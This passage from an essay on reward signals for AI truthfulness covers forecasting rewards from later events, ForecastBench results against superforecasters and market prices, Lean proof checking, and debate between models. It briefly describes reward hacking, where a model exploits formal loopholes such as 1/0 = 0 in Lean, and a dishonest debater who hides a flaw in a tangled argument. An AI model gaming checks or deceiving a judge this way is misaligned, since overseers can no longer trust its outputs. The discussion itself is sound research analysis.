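Later events can show whether a prediction was right, regardless of what anyone believed beforehand. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions that software generated from news articles. For each question, the model saw only articles from before a cutoff date and stated a probability p that the event would occur. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later articles to determine what happened. The reward was ln(p) if the event occurred and ln(1 − p) if it did not. When a model rates its own answers, this logarithmic reward can encourage it to give up on answering correctly. That incentive is absent here because the model can't choose which event it is scored on.

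On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, training reduced the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and the expected calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10. A model seven times as large, without this training, had a Brier score of 0.211. Turtel and colleagues, who work for a company that generates such training data, do not compare these scores with those of a constant forecast at the base rate. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning how often the events in such questions happen, which requires no insight into individual events.

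The way training software scales rewards can spoil the model's calibration. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model makes two attempts, stating 65% and 75%. Under the Brier score, the 75% attempt scores 0.06 higher if the event happens, and the 65% attempt scores 0.14 higher if it doesn't. Since 0.7 × 0.06 equals 0.3 × 0.14, neither attempt is favoured overall, and the model stays at 70% on average. But a common version of the software divides the difference in reward by the spread of the rewards, which makes both differences the same size. The higher attempt then does better 70% of the time, so training pushes the model towards 100%. *AlphaBet* (2026) analyses this effect for questions with several possible outcomes and reports that it made probabilities worse while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. Turtel and colleagues avoided the problem by only subtracting the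 average reward.

Single events are also noisy. When the true probability is 70%, a forecaster who says 90% gets a better score than one who says 70% on seven questions out of ten. The forecaster who says 70% does better in the long run, but it takes about 84 questions for the expected difference in their average scores to reach twice its standard error. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, dealt with this noise. Mantic generated 45,000 training questions, mostly about quantities, and based the reward partly on the outcome and partly on the forecast's agreement with those of several leading models. The resulting agent was about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 on a medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost.

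Mantic's remedy reintroduces opinion, this time from models. If the leading models share a misconception, the reward will reinforce it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes a similar trade-off between using outcomes and market prices as rewards. Outcomes are noisier, but prices can be biased.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search for information before forecasting questions from the betting site Polymarket. A filter removed pages published after each question's cutoff. Training reduced the expected calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, and the model did better than four much larger ones, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than all five models, and market traders scored 0.189. The test was hard because the models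 were limited to three searches and the researchers had left out questions that traders considered nearly settled.

One of the trained model's forecasts also shows that an outcome can reward poor reasoning. The question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, with a cutoff of 11 June. The model searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign and noted that he might change his approach if elected. It forecast 20%, and the question resolved to "no", which would have earned 0.96 out of 1 in training. A model that keeps relying on two-year-old news should score worse over many questions, but it can't learn this from any single outcome.

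### Are models as good as the best human forecasters?

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the other half concern data series such as share prices. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which appeared in July 2026, several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above them on market questions, a first for any AI system. (*AIA Forecaster* (2025) had reported a similar overall result for its own system eight months earlier.)

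The p-value for the difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was 0.41, and about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data therefore can't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't show it either. The institute acknowledges this, and considers equal accuracy better supported than an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to how the comparison measures human forecasters. Its *Not So Fast* says the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly working alone, although they do better in teams. The models have since answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that developers enter many systems, so one may eventually pass the human score by luck. But the comparison also favours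 the humans, because their score is the median of a group, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* noted, and a group's median usually beats its individual members.

The other objection bears more directly on whether a model can get beyond human opinion. For market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price, which already combines many people's opinions. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, calculates the score a forecaster would get by simply submitting the price. Scores are calculated as 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, so always forecasting 50% scores about 50.

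| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Dominus tested 527 entries, and 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters each beat the price without that correction, and Dominus argues that omitting it is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. The superforecasters' result rests on only 57 questions. Most of the systems on the leaderboard would therefore have done better by repeating the crowd's opinion, and at most one can reasonably be said to have improved on it.

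The Forecasting Research Institute planned another round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), an overview from 19 November, still relies on the July report. Meanwhile, Metaculus has tested AI systems against ten professional forecasters who answer the same questions in the same season, and it hides the professionals' forecasts so that the systems can't copy them. On its scale, zero means the two teams did equally well. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, when the teams had 99 questions in common.

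*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer result of −0.26, a gap far too small to show which team was better (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, down from nine in spring. In another Metaculus contest that summer, two AI systems finished ahead of more than 600 people. These results answer the objection about an outdated human baseline but don't fully answer the one about copying, since an AI system could still look up prices on other sites.

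Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are sceptical of predictions of superhuman AI, expect progress to stop near this point for geopolitical events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes their argument that such events are partly random and that trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. If they are right, training on events can produce a judge that is as good as the best human teams and much cheaper, but not clearly better.

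### From forecasts to other claims

Most human claims are not forecasts, but some imply one. A claim that crime is rising can be turned into a question about next year's official figures. A scientific finding can be turned into a question about whether it will replicate, although there are only hundreds of replications to train on. Causal claims are harder to check. Settling whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment would require knowing what employment would have been without the increase, which no one can observe.

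Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if A happens, how likely is B?") than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. To study causal forecasts, the institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv*. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows, which gives exact answers about cause and effect, but only within the game.

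### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a program that checks formal proofs can supply the reward. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way in 2024, by having it try to prove or disprove millions of statements in Lean, a formal language. Nobody had to know beforehand which statements were true. Even a statement that software had mistranslated from a textbook was useful practice, because a proof or disproof of the statement as written was still valid.

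Neither persuasive writing nor agreement with experts helps a proof pass a proof checker. Alexander notes that in mid-2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science ("Why would you ruin your career?", September 2026). A model trained on the forecasters' opinion would have learned the wrong answer, while a reward from the checker would have been right.

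The checker can confirm a correct proof but can't find one. If a model fails to prove a statement, the statement may be false, or the proof may be too hard for the model. A reward that counted every unproved statement as false would therefore train the model to reject true statements that are hard to prove. To show that a statement is false, the model has to prove its negation.

The formal statement may also differ from what people meant. Lean's standard mathematics library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so that users don't have to check for zero at every step. In that library, "some number has a reciprocal of 0" is a theorem, since 1/0 = 0, though it is false in ordinary mathematics. Rewarding a model for proofs encourages it to use such loopholes, so somebody still has to read the statement carefully.

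A proof can settle only the mathematical parts of an empirical paper, such as whether a formula for statistical power is correct. A proof checker would have to take the measurements as given.

### Debate before a judge

Debate is meant to improve human verdicts rather than replace them. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two models to argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, with a reward for the winner. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute. If one model presents an argument with a thousand steps, its opponent only has to dispute one, and the judge only has to check that one. The judge could then settle questions that would take far too long to work through alone.

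In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read and quote but the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% with no help, and model judges chose it 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks the same year, and found that judges did consistently better with debate than with one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong side. Debate clearly improved on judges answering alone when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but the results were mixed otherwise.

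In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tested debate on disputed facts. Their judges were people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and climate change. Judges who heard two AI advisers argue were 10% more accurate overall than those who heard only one. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream views and 4.7% for sceptics. Debate therefore moved some people towards the right answer against their prior beliefs, but it helped sceptics less, even though they most needed to change their minds. The test counted the answers that experts already accept as correct, so it can't show whether debate would help a judge see that the experts are wrong.

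Using debate to produce training labels would reduce the problem in the supplement example but not remove it. An opponent could point out that the impressive study had only twelve participants, and the raters might then accept 5% of the false claims instead of 20%. The model would still learn to predict the 25 mistakes that raters would make even after hearing the debate. By 2020, Barnes and Christiano had identified a harder case, in which a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and tangled that both sides know it must contain a flaw but neither can say where.

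### Which claims each signal can reach

| Signal | Claims it can reach | Time to a verdict | How it can still favour a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Any claim the model can process | Seconds | The model has absorbed the error, or the probe follows opinion |
| Events | Claims that imply a forecast | Days to decades | Luck, or copying the crowd |
| Machine-checked proof | Mathematics and parts of computer science | Immediate, once a proof exists | The formal statement means something else |
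| Debate | Any claim that people can argue about | Minutes to hours | The judge prefers the better arguer |

The signals that cover the most claims are also the closest to human opinion. A probe can rate all 1,000 supplement claims in seconds, but if its training text was wrong, no outside evidence corrects it. A clinical trial could overturn what every rater believed about a supplement, but it might take years and would settle only one or two of the claims.

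Developers might get around this if skill learned from one signal carried over to claims that the signal can't check. A model trained on thousands of forecasts might, for example, start to rate impressive-sounding studies as less reliable in general. Turtel's and Afifi's teams tested their models only on further forecasts, so their results don't show whether this happens. Researchers could test it directly with claims that most people accepted until a large trial contradicted them. They would take a model whose training data ended before the trial and check whether training it on unrelated events lowered the probability it assigned to those claims. They would also need to include popular claims that later trials confirmed, because a model that had merely become more skeptical of everything would assign lower probabilities to those too.
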